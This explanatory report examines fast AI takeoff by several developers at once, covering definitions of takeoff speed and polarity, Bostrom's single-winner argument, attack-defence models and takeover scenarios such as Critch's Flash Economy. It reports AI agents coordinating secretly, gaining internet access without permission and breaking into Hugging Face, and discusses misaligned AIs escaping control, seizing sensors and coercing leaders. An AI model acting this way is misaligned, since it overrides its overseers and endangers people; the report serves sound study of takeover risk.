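# Fast AI takeoff by several developers at once

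## Speed, polarity and the four kinds of takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. A fast multipolar takeoff is a hypothetical takeoff that lasts months or less, in which several developers, whether companies or governments, go through this period at overlapping times and none can dominate the others. Researchers have argued since the 2000s over both how long a takeoff would last and how many actors would hold power afterward.

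### What counts as fast

Calendar time is the most direct measure of takeoff speed. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from when a machine reaches roughly human level to when machine intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the book, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A system that matched a competent researcher on Monday and far surpassed all of humanity combined by Friday would have undergone a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

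Other writers use similar words for different lengths of time. *AI takeoff*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, defines a "hard" takeoff as one lasting anywhere from minutes to months. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes progress over months or years as slow. A six-month takeoff is therefore hard, moderate or slow depending on the author. From here on, "fast" means lasting months or less. This cutoff is useful when there are several developers because even months are short compared with the time governments usually take to negotiate an agreement. It includes Bostrom's fast category and the shorter end of his moderate one.

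Speed can also mean a break from the past trend. Katja Grace measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, a definition included in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a forum post that collects the rival usages. If scores on a test had risen five points a year and a new system raised them fifty points at once, that would be a ten-year jump. This definition measures surprise more than speed, because a very fast takeoff could still follow a curve that forecasters had predicted, as CeSIA also notes.

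Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be unlike anything in modern economic history. A takeoff that is slow by this definition could also include a transition from human-level to far superhuman AI that takes only months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes a model by the AI researcher Tom Davidson in which, under many settings, AI has already transformed the world substantially by the time it reaches full human level. The four-year doubling could then come before that transition.

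All of these measures are imprecise. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* also covers a proposal by Tobias Baumann, who objects that AI will probably pass humans in some fields long before others, so there is no single day when it becomes "human-level". He would track the share of economic activity carried out by autonomous AI systems. His objection matters most for fast takeoffs, because if a takeoff lasts only months, an uncertainty of a few months about when it began is as large as the duration being measured.

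### AI that does AI research

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition Good left implicit: one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building its successor.

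*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete version. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Once AI systems do AI research as well as experts, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. These systems would look for software advances, such as better training methods, better data, and code that does the same work on fewer chips. The developer could use each advance almost immediately.

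That last step completes the feedback loop. Ord writes the economists' version of it as *L* = *CA*, where *L* is the amount of AI labour, *C* the computing power devoted to research and *A* the efficiency of the software. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. The larger AI workforce then finds the next improvement sooner. Better chips could drive a similar loop, but they take years to design, manufacture and install, so the discussion of fast takeoffs centres on software.

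Many technologies make their developers more productive without setting off explosive growth. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next one arrives barely any sooner. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work, and this feedback becomes strong only from about that point. *Superintelligence 6* doubts the argument for a fast takeoff, and says the argument's most controversial step is the assumption that growth before crossover would be explosive or that crossover would be near.

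Chan and colleagues list the frictions that could slow the loop or stop it. Easy ideas run out, and researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's work. Experiments need chips and data, no matter how many researchers there are to design them. Some tasks may be hard to automate and delay the rest. Other tasks take a long time. A training run for a leading model can last three months or more, and if each round of improvement needed a new one, a two-week takeoff would be impossible. Ord calls the time needed to go round the loop once the generation time, and shows that progress cannot grow without limit in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, though growth can still be very rapid if it doesn't. Whether improvement sustains itself or fades depends on the returns to research effort, a number called *r* that researchers try to estimate with growth models.

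Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research work while people supervised it only at a high level, up from 1% in March. They judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion but are probably approaching that level. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus among experts on whether progress will accelerate or level off. It adds that new data may not settle the matter, because the two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works and can interpret the same data differently.

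### Polarity, and what to count

Polarity is the number of independent actors that hold comparable power. A world is unipolar if it has one such actor and multipolar if it has several. Sources differ on what they count as an actor. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, count superintelligent AI systems. CeSIA counts systems or organisations, without distinguishing between them.

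Counting developers can give a very different result from counting states or AI systems. If three American companies went through a takeoff and nobody else did, there would be several developers but only one state. If the US government then merged the three into a national project while a Chinese project kept pace, there would be two developers and two states. A company that runs a thousand copies of one model has a thousand AI systems but is one developer. The copies may compete for its chips, but the company can switch them off without any rival's agreement.

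In one real case of many systems under a single developer, OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 of its AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A count of developers gives one actor here, although OpenAI had ordered none of this. A developer is a single actor only as far as it controls its systems. If the systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers or users did not intend, and are also out of control, the systems themselves have to be counted instead. Similar systems from rival companies might even act together. In this report, "multipolar" without further qualification means that there are several developers, each assumed to still control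 its systems.

Speed and polarity together give four combinations:

| | One developer dominates (unipolar) | Several developers hold comparable power (multipolar) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** (months or less) | One company automates its research in March, and by June nobody else can stop it. | Three companies automate their research within weeks of one another, and all three have far superhuman AI by the autumn. |
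| **Slow** (years or more) | One company stays slightly ahead for six years and finally turns its lead into control over the rest. | Dozens of companies improve their systems over a decade and copy one another's methods as they go. |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called the fast unipolar case "foom", in which a single AI rapidly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. CeSIA sees elements of the multipolar pattern in today's industry, where laboratories quickly adopt one another's techniques. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, defended the counterintuitive slow unipolar case by analogy with historical examples. Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a superiority large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else.

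The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in a long debate, is the nearest early example of the fast multipolar case. Hanson denied that one project, or even a small set of projects, would outstrip the rest of the world. People often class him under slow takeoff for that reason, which is a mistake according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, because he also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months. He still fits the fast multipolar category imperfectly. The economy's doubling time doesn't measure how long AI takes to get from human level to far beyond it, and he had a different technology in mind, software that emulates individual human brains.

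### What "nearly the same time" means

Two developers who are three months apart will be in takeoff at the same time only if the leader's takeoff lasts longer than three months. Let *T* be the length of a takeoff and *L* the time lead, which is the delay before the follower reaches the capability the leader had. If both developers need the same time *T*, the leader's takeoff runs from 0 to *T* and the follower's from *L* to *L* + *T*. The takeoffs overlap for *T* − *L* if the lead is shorter than the takeoff, and otherwise they do not overlap.

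If one developer has a three-month lead over another, their takeoffs overlap for 21 months when each takes two years. A six-month takeoff, which still counts as fast, gives three months of overlap. In a two-week takeoff, the leader finishes about eleven weeks before the follower begins. "Nearly the same time" therefore has to mean that the lead, *L*, is short compared with the length of the takeoff, *T*, so the faster the takeoff, the closer together the developers must start. Bostrom's argument that a fast takeoff has one winner depends on the same comparison.

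A time lead is easy to confuse with the capability gap, which is how much more capable the leader is at a given moment. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a developer with a three-month lead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead is six and a half doublings, which makes the leader about 90 times as capable. Ord cites this widening gap as a reason to expect AI-driven research to favour a single winner.

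Several developers can go through takeoff at the same time without several remaining afterwards. In a simple model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, a takeoff ends when an AI is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. The leader can strike after its takeoff plus the time an attack needs. The follower, which starts later, is safe only after that lag, its own takeoff and the time a defence needs. If the two takeoffs are equally long, their length doesn't affect the outcome, and the leader wins whenever an attack takes less time than the lag plus the defence. This departs from the intuition Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start with, that one winner emerges when the rise to power is quick compared with the lag. With a three-month lag and a one-month attack, for example, the leader wins even if each takeoff lasts two years and the two overlap for 21 months. The result depends on the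 assumption that nobody can prepare a defence before finishing takeoff, which is doubtful for a company or a state with human staff and older weapons.

### Why the fast multipolar case matters

A slow takeoff with several developers gives them time to negotiate, check on one another and correct their mistakes. In a fast takeoff with a single leader, that leader can at least slow down without asking anyone. In a fast takeoff with several developers, slowing down requires rivals to reach an agreement within months or weeks. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the challenges of such a period will arrive far faster than human institutions are designed to handle. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, and that the prospect might tempt rivals to strike or threaten first.

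People disagree about whether several powers would be better for humanity than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think they would, and ask readers to imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single victorious AI would then have only a one in ten chance of being on humanity's side, while in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be. This reasoning assumes that the chances are independent, but if all the developers used the same flawed method, they would fail together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that long wars between AIs could cause human casualties. A commenter on *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* considers competitive, multipolar takeoff the most worrying kind, because competition would direct all available resources towards winning and leave little for people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the danger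 in a way that covers both cases, since humans could permanently lose power to one AI system or to many competing ones.

Writers often claim that fast multipolar takeoff has had less attention than it deserves, and some standard definitions support this. The LessWrong wiki defines a hard takeoff as a "local" increase in capability, which nearly rules out one spread over several developers. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) restricts "multipolar" instead, to a scenario in which AI agents stagnate before any of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, for example because of an international treaty. CeSIA treats speed and polarity as separate dimensions but still pairs fast with unipolar and slow with multipolar. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which favors multipolar AI, as its title shows, complains that there are few coherent visions of multipolar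 futures at all.

These are a handful of texts, and definitions are better evidence of how people classify the possibilities than of how much work has gone into each. Hanson wrote years ago about rapid growth without a dominant project, and Chan and colleagues assume a fast takeoff in which rivals remain when they warn about pre-emptive action. The claim of neglect would be wrong if the literature's frameworks, written scenarios and growth models regularly included a fast takeoff by several developers at once and followed what those developers did to each other.

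## The argument that a fast takeoff has one winner

The best-known argument that a fast takeoff would leave one project in charge is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares the length of the takeoff with the usual lag between rival projects. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects can go through it together without any of them getting far enough ahead to dominate. For takeoffs of intermediate length, he thinks either outcome is quite possible.

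He expects a two-week takeoff to have a single winner but makes no firm prediction about a six-month takeoff, which falls in his middle range.

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The leader's time lead is longer than the takeoff.
2. The follower cannot close that lead by copying the leader.
3. The leader's advantage compounds until it is decisive.
4. The leader uses its advantage to stop the others.
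5. Therefore one developer ends up in control.

The argument depends on the last three premises but not the first. Even if two projects go through takeoff together, one may end up far enough ahead to dominate the other, provided the leader's advantage compounds quickly enough.

### How far rivals trail one another

Bostrom's main evidence about time leads is a set of six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The table gives his approximate figures and adds how long two six-month AI takeoffs would have overlapped with the same lead between them.

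| Technology | Time lead | Overlap of two six-month takeoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months | none |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months | none |
| Satellite launch | 4 months | 2 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month | 5 months |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months | 2 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months | none |

All six leads are longer than two weeks, but only three are longer than six months. So the record supports the first premise for a takeoff of days or weeks, and is evenly split for one of six months. The sample is also small and comes from a single rivalry, in which both sides had to build a lot of hardware.

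Mathematical inventions may be a closer analogy for AI software, since they need no new factories. Academics discovered two central ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers at a British government agency had known them since the early 1970s. A software lead can evidently last for years if its holder keeps it secret.

Leads have shrunk over the centuries. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, and no country could keep a weapon to itself for that long today. Bostrom accepts that globalisation and surveillance may shorten leads further, but he doubts they will disappear. Some projects will have better staff or happen to find better ideas, and a rival that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. These analogies are only a stopgap, because researchers can directly measure how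 far apart today's AI developers are.

### Copying, and the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

A follower can often learn something from the leader with less effort than the leader spent learning it, which Bostrom calls a headwind for the leader. In several of the six races, the follower benefited from espionage or published information. Just knowing that something works also encourages others to try it.

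Bostrom doesn't expect the leader's disadvantage to keep growing as the gap widens, because a developer that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances or have the systems to use them. The leader might also sabotage its rivals or prevent leaks. Bostrom adds that a project run by a single AI would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe. That advantage depends on an AI whose parts all share its goals, so a company with thousands of human staff doesn't have it yet.

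Yudkowsky and Hanson debated much the same issue on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of the others, because an AI that improved its own design would make advances its rivals didn't have. Hanson expected insights and parts to spread among projects. He thought an AI project that traded with others would do better than one that had to invent everything itself, so growth could be very fast and still be spread over much of the economy.

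Hanson estimated from historical data that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Bostrom notes that if growth sped up again by a similar factor, the economy would double about every two weeks.

History partly supports Hanson's view that fast growth need not produce a single winner. The Industrial Revolution took hundreds of years to spread around the world, far longer than the industrial economy took to double, and the countries that industrialised early gained enormous power over those that hadn't. But several countries industrialised early, and none came to rule the others. A fast takeoff could follow the same pattern, with a few developers close together at the front and everyone else far behind.

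Hoffman points out in *Paths to singleton* that the dispute depends on whether developers make the most money by selling each advance as soon as it is ready. If they do, anyone with capital can buy the advances, and no project gains much from being first. If most progress instead stays inside the project that made it, the leader can at some point stop trying to earn money and put all of its AI labour into improving its AI. Secrecy alone wouldn't guarantee a growing lead, because secrets leak and each further gain in intelligence may be worth less than the last. And if a developer rents out its AI but hides the code, a wealthy rival can still use that AI to build its own.

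All of these channels take time, however. If a follower needs three months to copy a new technique, it will stay about three months behind in a ten-year takeoff, but in a three-month takeoff it will finish copying the leader's first technique just as the leader completes the takeoff. Hanson's position holds in a takeoff this short only if copying speeds up along with research, or if the leader keeps renting out its newest systems.

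### When a small lead becomes decisive

Bostrom's third premise covers the case in which two takeoffs overlap. In his example, a takeoff lasts one year and the leader is six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to get from human level to crossover, after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, while the follower reaches crossover only in month 15. Although the two takeoffs overlapped for half a year, the leader has three months to disable a rival that hasn't yet begun its own explosive growth.

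The example depends heavily on the length of the lead. With a one-month lead and the same schedule, the follower is two months past crossover when the leader finishes, and has only a month to go. The leader might still win, but it would face a strong opponent and have little time. The outcome in this example depends on how long the lead is relative to the last, explosive stage, which can be much shorter than the whole takeoff.

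Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, points out that before crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world is then probably improving about as fast as the leader. If so, a leader has few ways to pull away until its own AI does most of the work of improving itself.

A large capability gap does not always bring an equally large advantage in a conflict. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* argues that many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they grow, so extra computing power gives only a little more foresight. If every additional day of forecasting doubled the computation needed, a thousandfold advantage in computing would let the leader see only ten days further ahead. A modest lead would then not be enough for dominance. The paper allows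 for one exception, in which a project gets ahead by luck and makes that temporary lead decisive before the others catch up.

The size of the world is another obstacle. The discussion of *Superintelligence 7* included an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Christiano answered that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a project needn't outproduce the whole economy if it could overpower the armies or steal what it needed. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences.

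He still agreed with Bostrom about very rapid change, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. If AI research abruptly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception. He and Bostrom therefore disagree more about how likely an abrupt change is than about what would follow from one.

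In the *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* section of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let the coalition destroy that army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. AI research might compress decades of military progress into a short time. But the coalition had already built its weapons, whereas a developer that has just finished takeoff has designs, software and whatever its factories can make in the next month. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

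### Would the leader stop the others?

In the clearest precedent for the fourth premise, the leader held back. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell, John von Neumann and others advocated threatening or launching a first strike to preserve this monopoly, but the government did neither. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have taken control of nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union's opponents could easily have outvoted it.

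The United States might not have won even if it had struck. A participant in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion argued that losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from far greater losses in 1941 and 1942. If so, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, and the episode isn't an example of a country declining to use one.

Bostrom gives several reasons why people in such a position might hold back. They are often unwilling to risk what they have for a chance of much more. They may have moral rules against conquest, or be unsure what would follow it. They also have to trust the people they would seize power with. If sixty people in a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can later exclude the remaining twenty-five, so everyone in the original group has reason to fear being excluded at some stage.

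An AI acting as a single agent wouldn't have this last problem, and it might lack the other inhibitions too. Better technology would also make acting easier and less destructive. Bostrom imagines a state that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to give up their weapons. Scott Alexander similarly suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the first holder of superintelligence might be able to change a rival's regime without bloodshed, and so would have a strong incentive to act.

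The premise is thus most plausible for a misaligned AI that has escaped its developer's control. It is weaker for a company, whose staff, board and government could all object. Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they think is close to takeoff. If they succeeded, the decision whether to stop rivals would fall to a state, which is better able than a company to stop foreign rivals and has more reason to try.

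### One winner after a slow takeoff

Speed and polarity (the number of winners) are separate questions because a short takeoff might produce several winners and a long one might produce only one. Hanson described the first possibility. Kokotajlo proposed the second in 2019, in reply to people who expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many projects and coalitions to check any leader.

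He argues from history that a country 30 years ahead of its rivals in the industrial era could have dominated them. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress takes between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are common. A project could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage in a takeoff with no sudden jump, as long as it kept its innovations to itself.

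The argument's weak point is its assumption that secrets spread more slowly than research advances. If AI made both ten times faster, 30 years of progress would take three years, but the leader's head start would also shrink to a tenth of its length, so a dominant lead would be no easier to get than it is now. A company with better AI may also lack the advanced factories, ships and guns that a country 30 years ahead would have.

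Christiano objected that a developer that sells its technology can spend the revenue on more chips and research, while one that hoards it depends on outside funding. Kokotajlo replied that investors and parent companies often fund unprofitable projects for years. But in an economy growing this fast, the people rich enough to fund a project one year would soon be poor compared with those who had sold AI in the meantime, so a developer that hoarded its technology would still fall behind.

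A company can get around this by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government can do so by taxing the booming economy and spending the proceeds on a secret project of its own. Kokotajlo nevertheless wrote in a note added to his essay that the original argument "made a big mistake", though he still thought the outcome possible.

That possibility means that the speed of a takeoff doesn't determine whether it has one winner or several. Hanson's fast growth without a winner and Kokotajlo's slow takeoff with one are both coherent. In each, the number of winners depends on whether advances reach the rivals faster than the leader can make new ones.

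### Attack, defence and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also use their model to work out how likely a single winner is. In the model, the leader wins if an attack takes less time than the lag and the defence together. These three times can be ordered by length in six ways. In four of them, the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, so the leader wins whatever the exact numbers. The second AI has a chance only in the two orders where the attack time is longest. As an illustration, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider someone who expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and defences that take about half as long as attacks. With the probabilities they assign to this person's views, the chance of a single winner is at least 92%.

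Other inputs reverse the result. With an average lag of 60 days, a six-day attack and a three-day defence, the leader is almost certain to win. With an average lag of 15 days, a 30-day attack and a three-day defence, its chance of winning is about 0.3%. These are worked examples, not forecasts, and nobody knows how long an attack by a far superhuman AI would take.

Cybersecurity may offer a clue to whether the leading AI could defeat a rival. Suppose an attacker and a defender can each find one flaw in the defender's software. They'll probably find different ones, so the attacker gets in. As both invest more, the defender may find and repair nearly every flaw, so the balance can shift towards defence. Two far superhuman AIs could search very thoroughly, which would improve the defender's chances. But the leader might strike before its rival had finished searching.

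The model also gives reason to doubt Bostrom's example of a takeoff that speeds up at the end. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say the takeoff's shape would make no difference because it doesn't change the lag, the attack time or the defence time. They concede that this follows from treating every attack as certain to succeed or certain to fail. If the chance of success instead depends on how capable the two sides are at the time, a takeoff that widens the gap favours the leader. This assumption seems more realistic, and it leaves Bostrom's third premise unrefuted.

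In later versions, each AI chooses whether to attack. If two AIs both know which is ahead, the leader will nearly always attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty. Uncertainty about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive. An AI might be sure that the gap is six months but think it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. If it is behind, its rival may strike before its own attack is ready, so it has a strong reason to build a defence first.

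More rivals have a similar effect. A developer trying to win has to divide its resources to beat them all, while guarding against an attack from each. If an attack had an 80% chance of defeating each of four rivals, and the chances were independent, the attacker would defeat all four only about 41% of the time. The chances might not be independent, since a weakness in software that all four use would expose them together. Having more projects also tends to shorten the lag between the first and the second. On this model, a takeoff is far less likely to end with one winner if five developers are close together and unsure of their ranking than if there are two and both know which is ahead.

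### Whether several powers would last

Even if the argument for one winner fails and three developers come out of a fast takeoff about equally strong, they may not remain three for long. Hoffman observes that a multipolar world can turn into a singleton (Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top), while a singleton would have the motive and the means to prevent any rival from arising. If change can go only one way, even a small yearly risk makes one power the likely eventual result. With a constant 2% chance each year that one developer takes over, the chance of several powers lasting a century would be about 13%.

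A singleton could also form without conquest. Bostrom says it could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a set of global norms with effective enforcement. Three developers might sign a treaty strong enough to prevent any of them from attacking, and by his definition that treaty could make the world a singleton. All three developers would still exist, but they could no longer act independently on the most important matters.

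The claim that a singleton can't break up is weaker. Hoffman assumes that agents with the same goals coordinate well enough to count as one. That may be true of copies of an AI, but plainly false of most governments and companies. The problem Bostrom describes among a hundred conspirators doesn't go away once they have won, and a ruling group of humans could split into rival factions, each with its own AI systems. The claim is most convincing when a single AI is in charge.

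For several powers to last, the yearly risk has to fall fast enough that the total stays small. If it began at 2% and halved every year, several powers would have about a 96% chance of lasting indefinitely. That would require defences good enough to prevent any surprise attack from disabling a rival, including attacks with weapons invented later. Leads would also have to stay short, whether because developers trade and copy or because extra intelligence brings diminishing benefits. Hoffman notes that if the benefits grew instead, and AI research remained the best available investment, the leader could gain an insurmountable advantage by reinvesting, without attacking anyone.

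Conquest would also have to remain unattractive. Strong countries don't seize everything from weak ones partly because much of a country's wealth lies in its people, and war destroys that wealth. AI could remove this protection, because a victor could run copies of its own systems on captured chips. A defender could make its chips and software useless to anyone who captured them, and the remaining powers could agree to punish an attacker together. Such an agreement would work only if they could act before the attacker used what it captured.

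All of this would be hardest during the takeoff, when weapons and leads change fastest and the developers have only months to build defences or negotiate. Later, as technology approached its physical limits, the leader would have less room to pull away and new weapons would appear less often. If several powers survived until then, one would be much less likely to defeat the rest.

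## Frameworks, scenarios and surveys that combine speed with polarity

If researchers have neglected fast takeoffs by several developers, such takeoffs should be hard to find in the schemes they use to sort AI futures. We can check this in the literature on AI takeover, meaning outcomes in which AI systems with goals that are bad by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Seven takeover stories were prominent by 2021. Christiano wrote three of them, the AI researcher Andrew Critch two and Kokotajlo one. The seventh is the classic "brain in a box" story, which most people know from Bostrom's book. In the table, "fast" means a sudden jump in ability, far quicker than expected from past progress, and the third column counts AI systems, not developers.

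| Story | Speed | Who takes over | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One system | A single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. |
| Flash Economy | Fast | Many systems | Several AIs become superintelligent within months and take over production. |
| Production Web | Slow | Many systems | Automated companies that maximise output gradually crowd people out. |
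| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many systems | AIs pursue crude targets, such as fewer reported crimes, and people lose influence bit by bit. |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many systems | AIs that have learned to seek influence take control during a crisis. |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many systems | AIs trained to make the world look good seize the sensors by which people judge it. |
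| Soft takeoff with one winner | Slow | One system | One AI buys more hardware, pulls ahead and defeats all opposition. |

Five of the seven stories involve many systems, but of those only Flash Economy is fast, and the other four are slow. This supports the claim that fast, multipolar takeoff is neglected, but only weakly, because seven influential stories are a small sample. They are also all about misaligned AI. A fast takeoff in which three companies kept control of their systems, and then fought or made peace, wouldn't count as an AI takeover, so its absence from the list doesn't show that nobody has considered it.

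### The Flash Economy

Critch tells the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay about how humanity could die out without any single person, company or AI being the cause. It begins when a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency it wants people to use. The same day, it releases free software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build "decentralised autonomous organisations", programs that look for business deals, broker them by email and take a cut in the new currency. There are five by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

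Better bargaining software earns the organisations more money, so they acquire computing power and run experiments. By day 90, many of them can predict human institutions, including the stock market, very reliably, and many have started their own AI research programmes. One sets up anonymous news sites and leaks true information about companies, which makes those companies more willing to make deals. By day 150, the organisations have agreements with almost every major company. Within six months, they are having mines, robots and well-defended factories built.

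Most people are delighted. In the second half of the year, an organisation that has grown rich on the stock market builds free houses, 10,000 a day at first and about 100,000 a day by month 12. Many homeowners, who might object to falling house prices, receive free cars and yachts. Some officials worry, but governments are slow to oppose something that seems to benefit everyone. Early in the second year, one organisation persuades every nuclear power to disarm, in part by using armed drones to pressure some of the leaders.

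Three of the organisations then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the other two, but to avoid conflict they divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own. People realise too late that this economy was never aimed at their survival. It gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

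The truce keeps the story multipolar, but Critch doesn't explain it enough. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and gives rise to five more a day. If none ran short of materials, the number of factories would grow sixfold every day, so an organisation three days ahead of its rival would have 216 times as many. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an AI that knows it is ahead nearly always attacks unless failure would be very damaging to it. The leader in Critch's story may hold back because its rivals' factories are too well defended, or because it can't tell how strong its rivals are, but Critch doesn't say.

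Flash Economy is also a poor example of several developers in takeoff together. Its AI systems all descend from one company's software release, and CoinMart has no rival laboratory a few months behind it. The systems reach similar abilities because they start from the same free tools at about the same time, so none has the time lead on which the usual argument for a single winner depends. The story has dozens of actors if we count AI systems but only one if we count leading developers, in which case none of the seven stories is both fast and multipolar.

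Critch is more concerned with competitive pressure than with speed. In his slower version, the Production Web, rival software companies automate management over several years, and people lose control in much the same way. He argues that aligning or shutting down any one company's AI might not stop the process, because another company would take over its part. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to stop one person. But speed does affect the chances of a response. In the Production Web, regulators have years to act, even if they fail to. In the Flash Economy, the flaws in the systems' goals might be fairly easy to correct, but the systems are running much of the economy before anyone organises an attempt.

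### Schemes that treat speed and polarity separately

A story bundles many assumptions together, so it is hard to tell which of them it depends on. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a 2021 project to map disagreements about AI risk, takes the bundle apart. The model in it, by Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth, is a network of linked hypotheses. One is that AI ability will jump around the time when machines can do almost all economically relevant mental work. Another is that AI will then improve itself explosively. Separate parts of the network cover how fast the economy grows afterwards and whether many comparably powerful systems exist or only a few. The model can express four well-known positions:

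| Position | Jump near human level | Intelligence explosion | Economic growth afterwards | Many comparable systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Accelerates too abruptly for any significant doubling on the way | No |
| Christiano | No | Yes | Accelerates through complete doublings of about a year | Yes |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months | Yes |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles every few years or more slowly | Yes |

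If "fast" refers to economic growth, two of the four positions, Christiano's and Hanson's, are fast and multipolar. This combination may therefore seem neglected partly because people often class both men under slow takeoff.

Martin and Eth draw no direct link from speed to concentration. They note that even in an intelligence explosion, all projects could accelerate equally, so that none pulls ahead. In their model, speed affects concentration indirectly, by changing things such as copying and secrecy. A sudden jump in ability has a more direct effect, because one project will presumably make the jump first and be the sole leader, at least initially.

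The chance of a jump depends partly on how many breakthroughs are still missing. If there are only a few, the last one may take AI from far below human level to human level. If there are a hundred, each is a small step, and the last adds little to systems that were already almost as useful. Martin and Eth provisionally count up to nine further breakthroughs as few and ten to a hundred as an intermediate number. They make an exception for technologies that do almost nothing until they are complete. For example, a 99% complete emulation of a human brain would presumably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities, so whoever finished first would be far ahead, however many steps it took.

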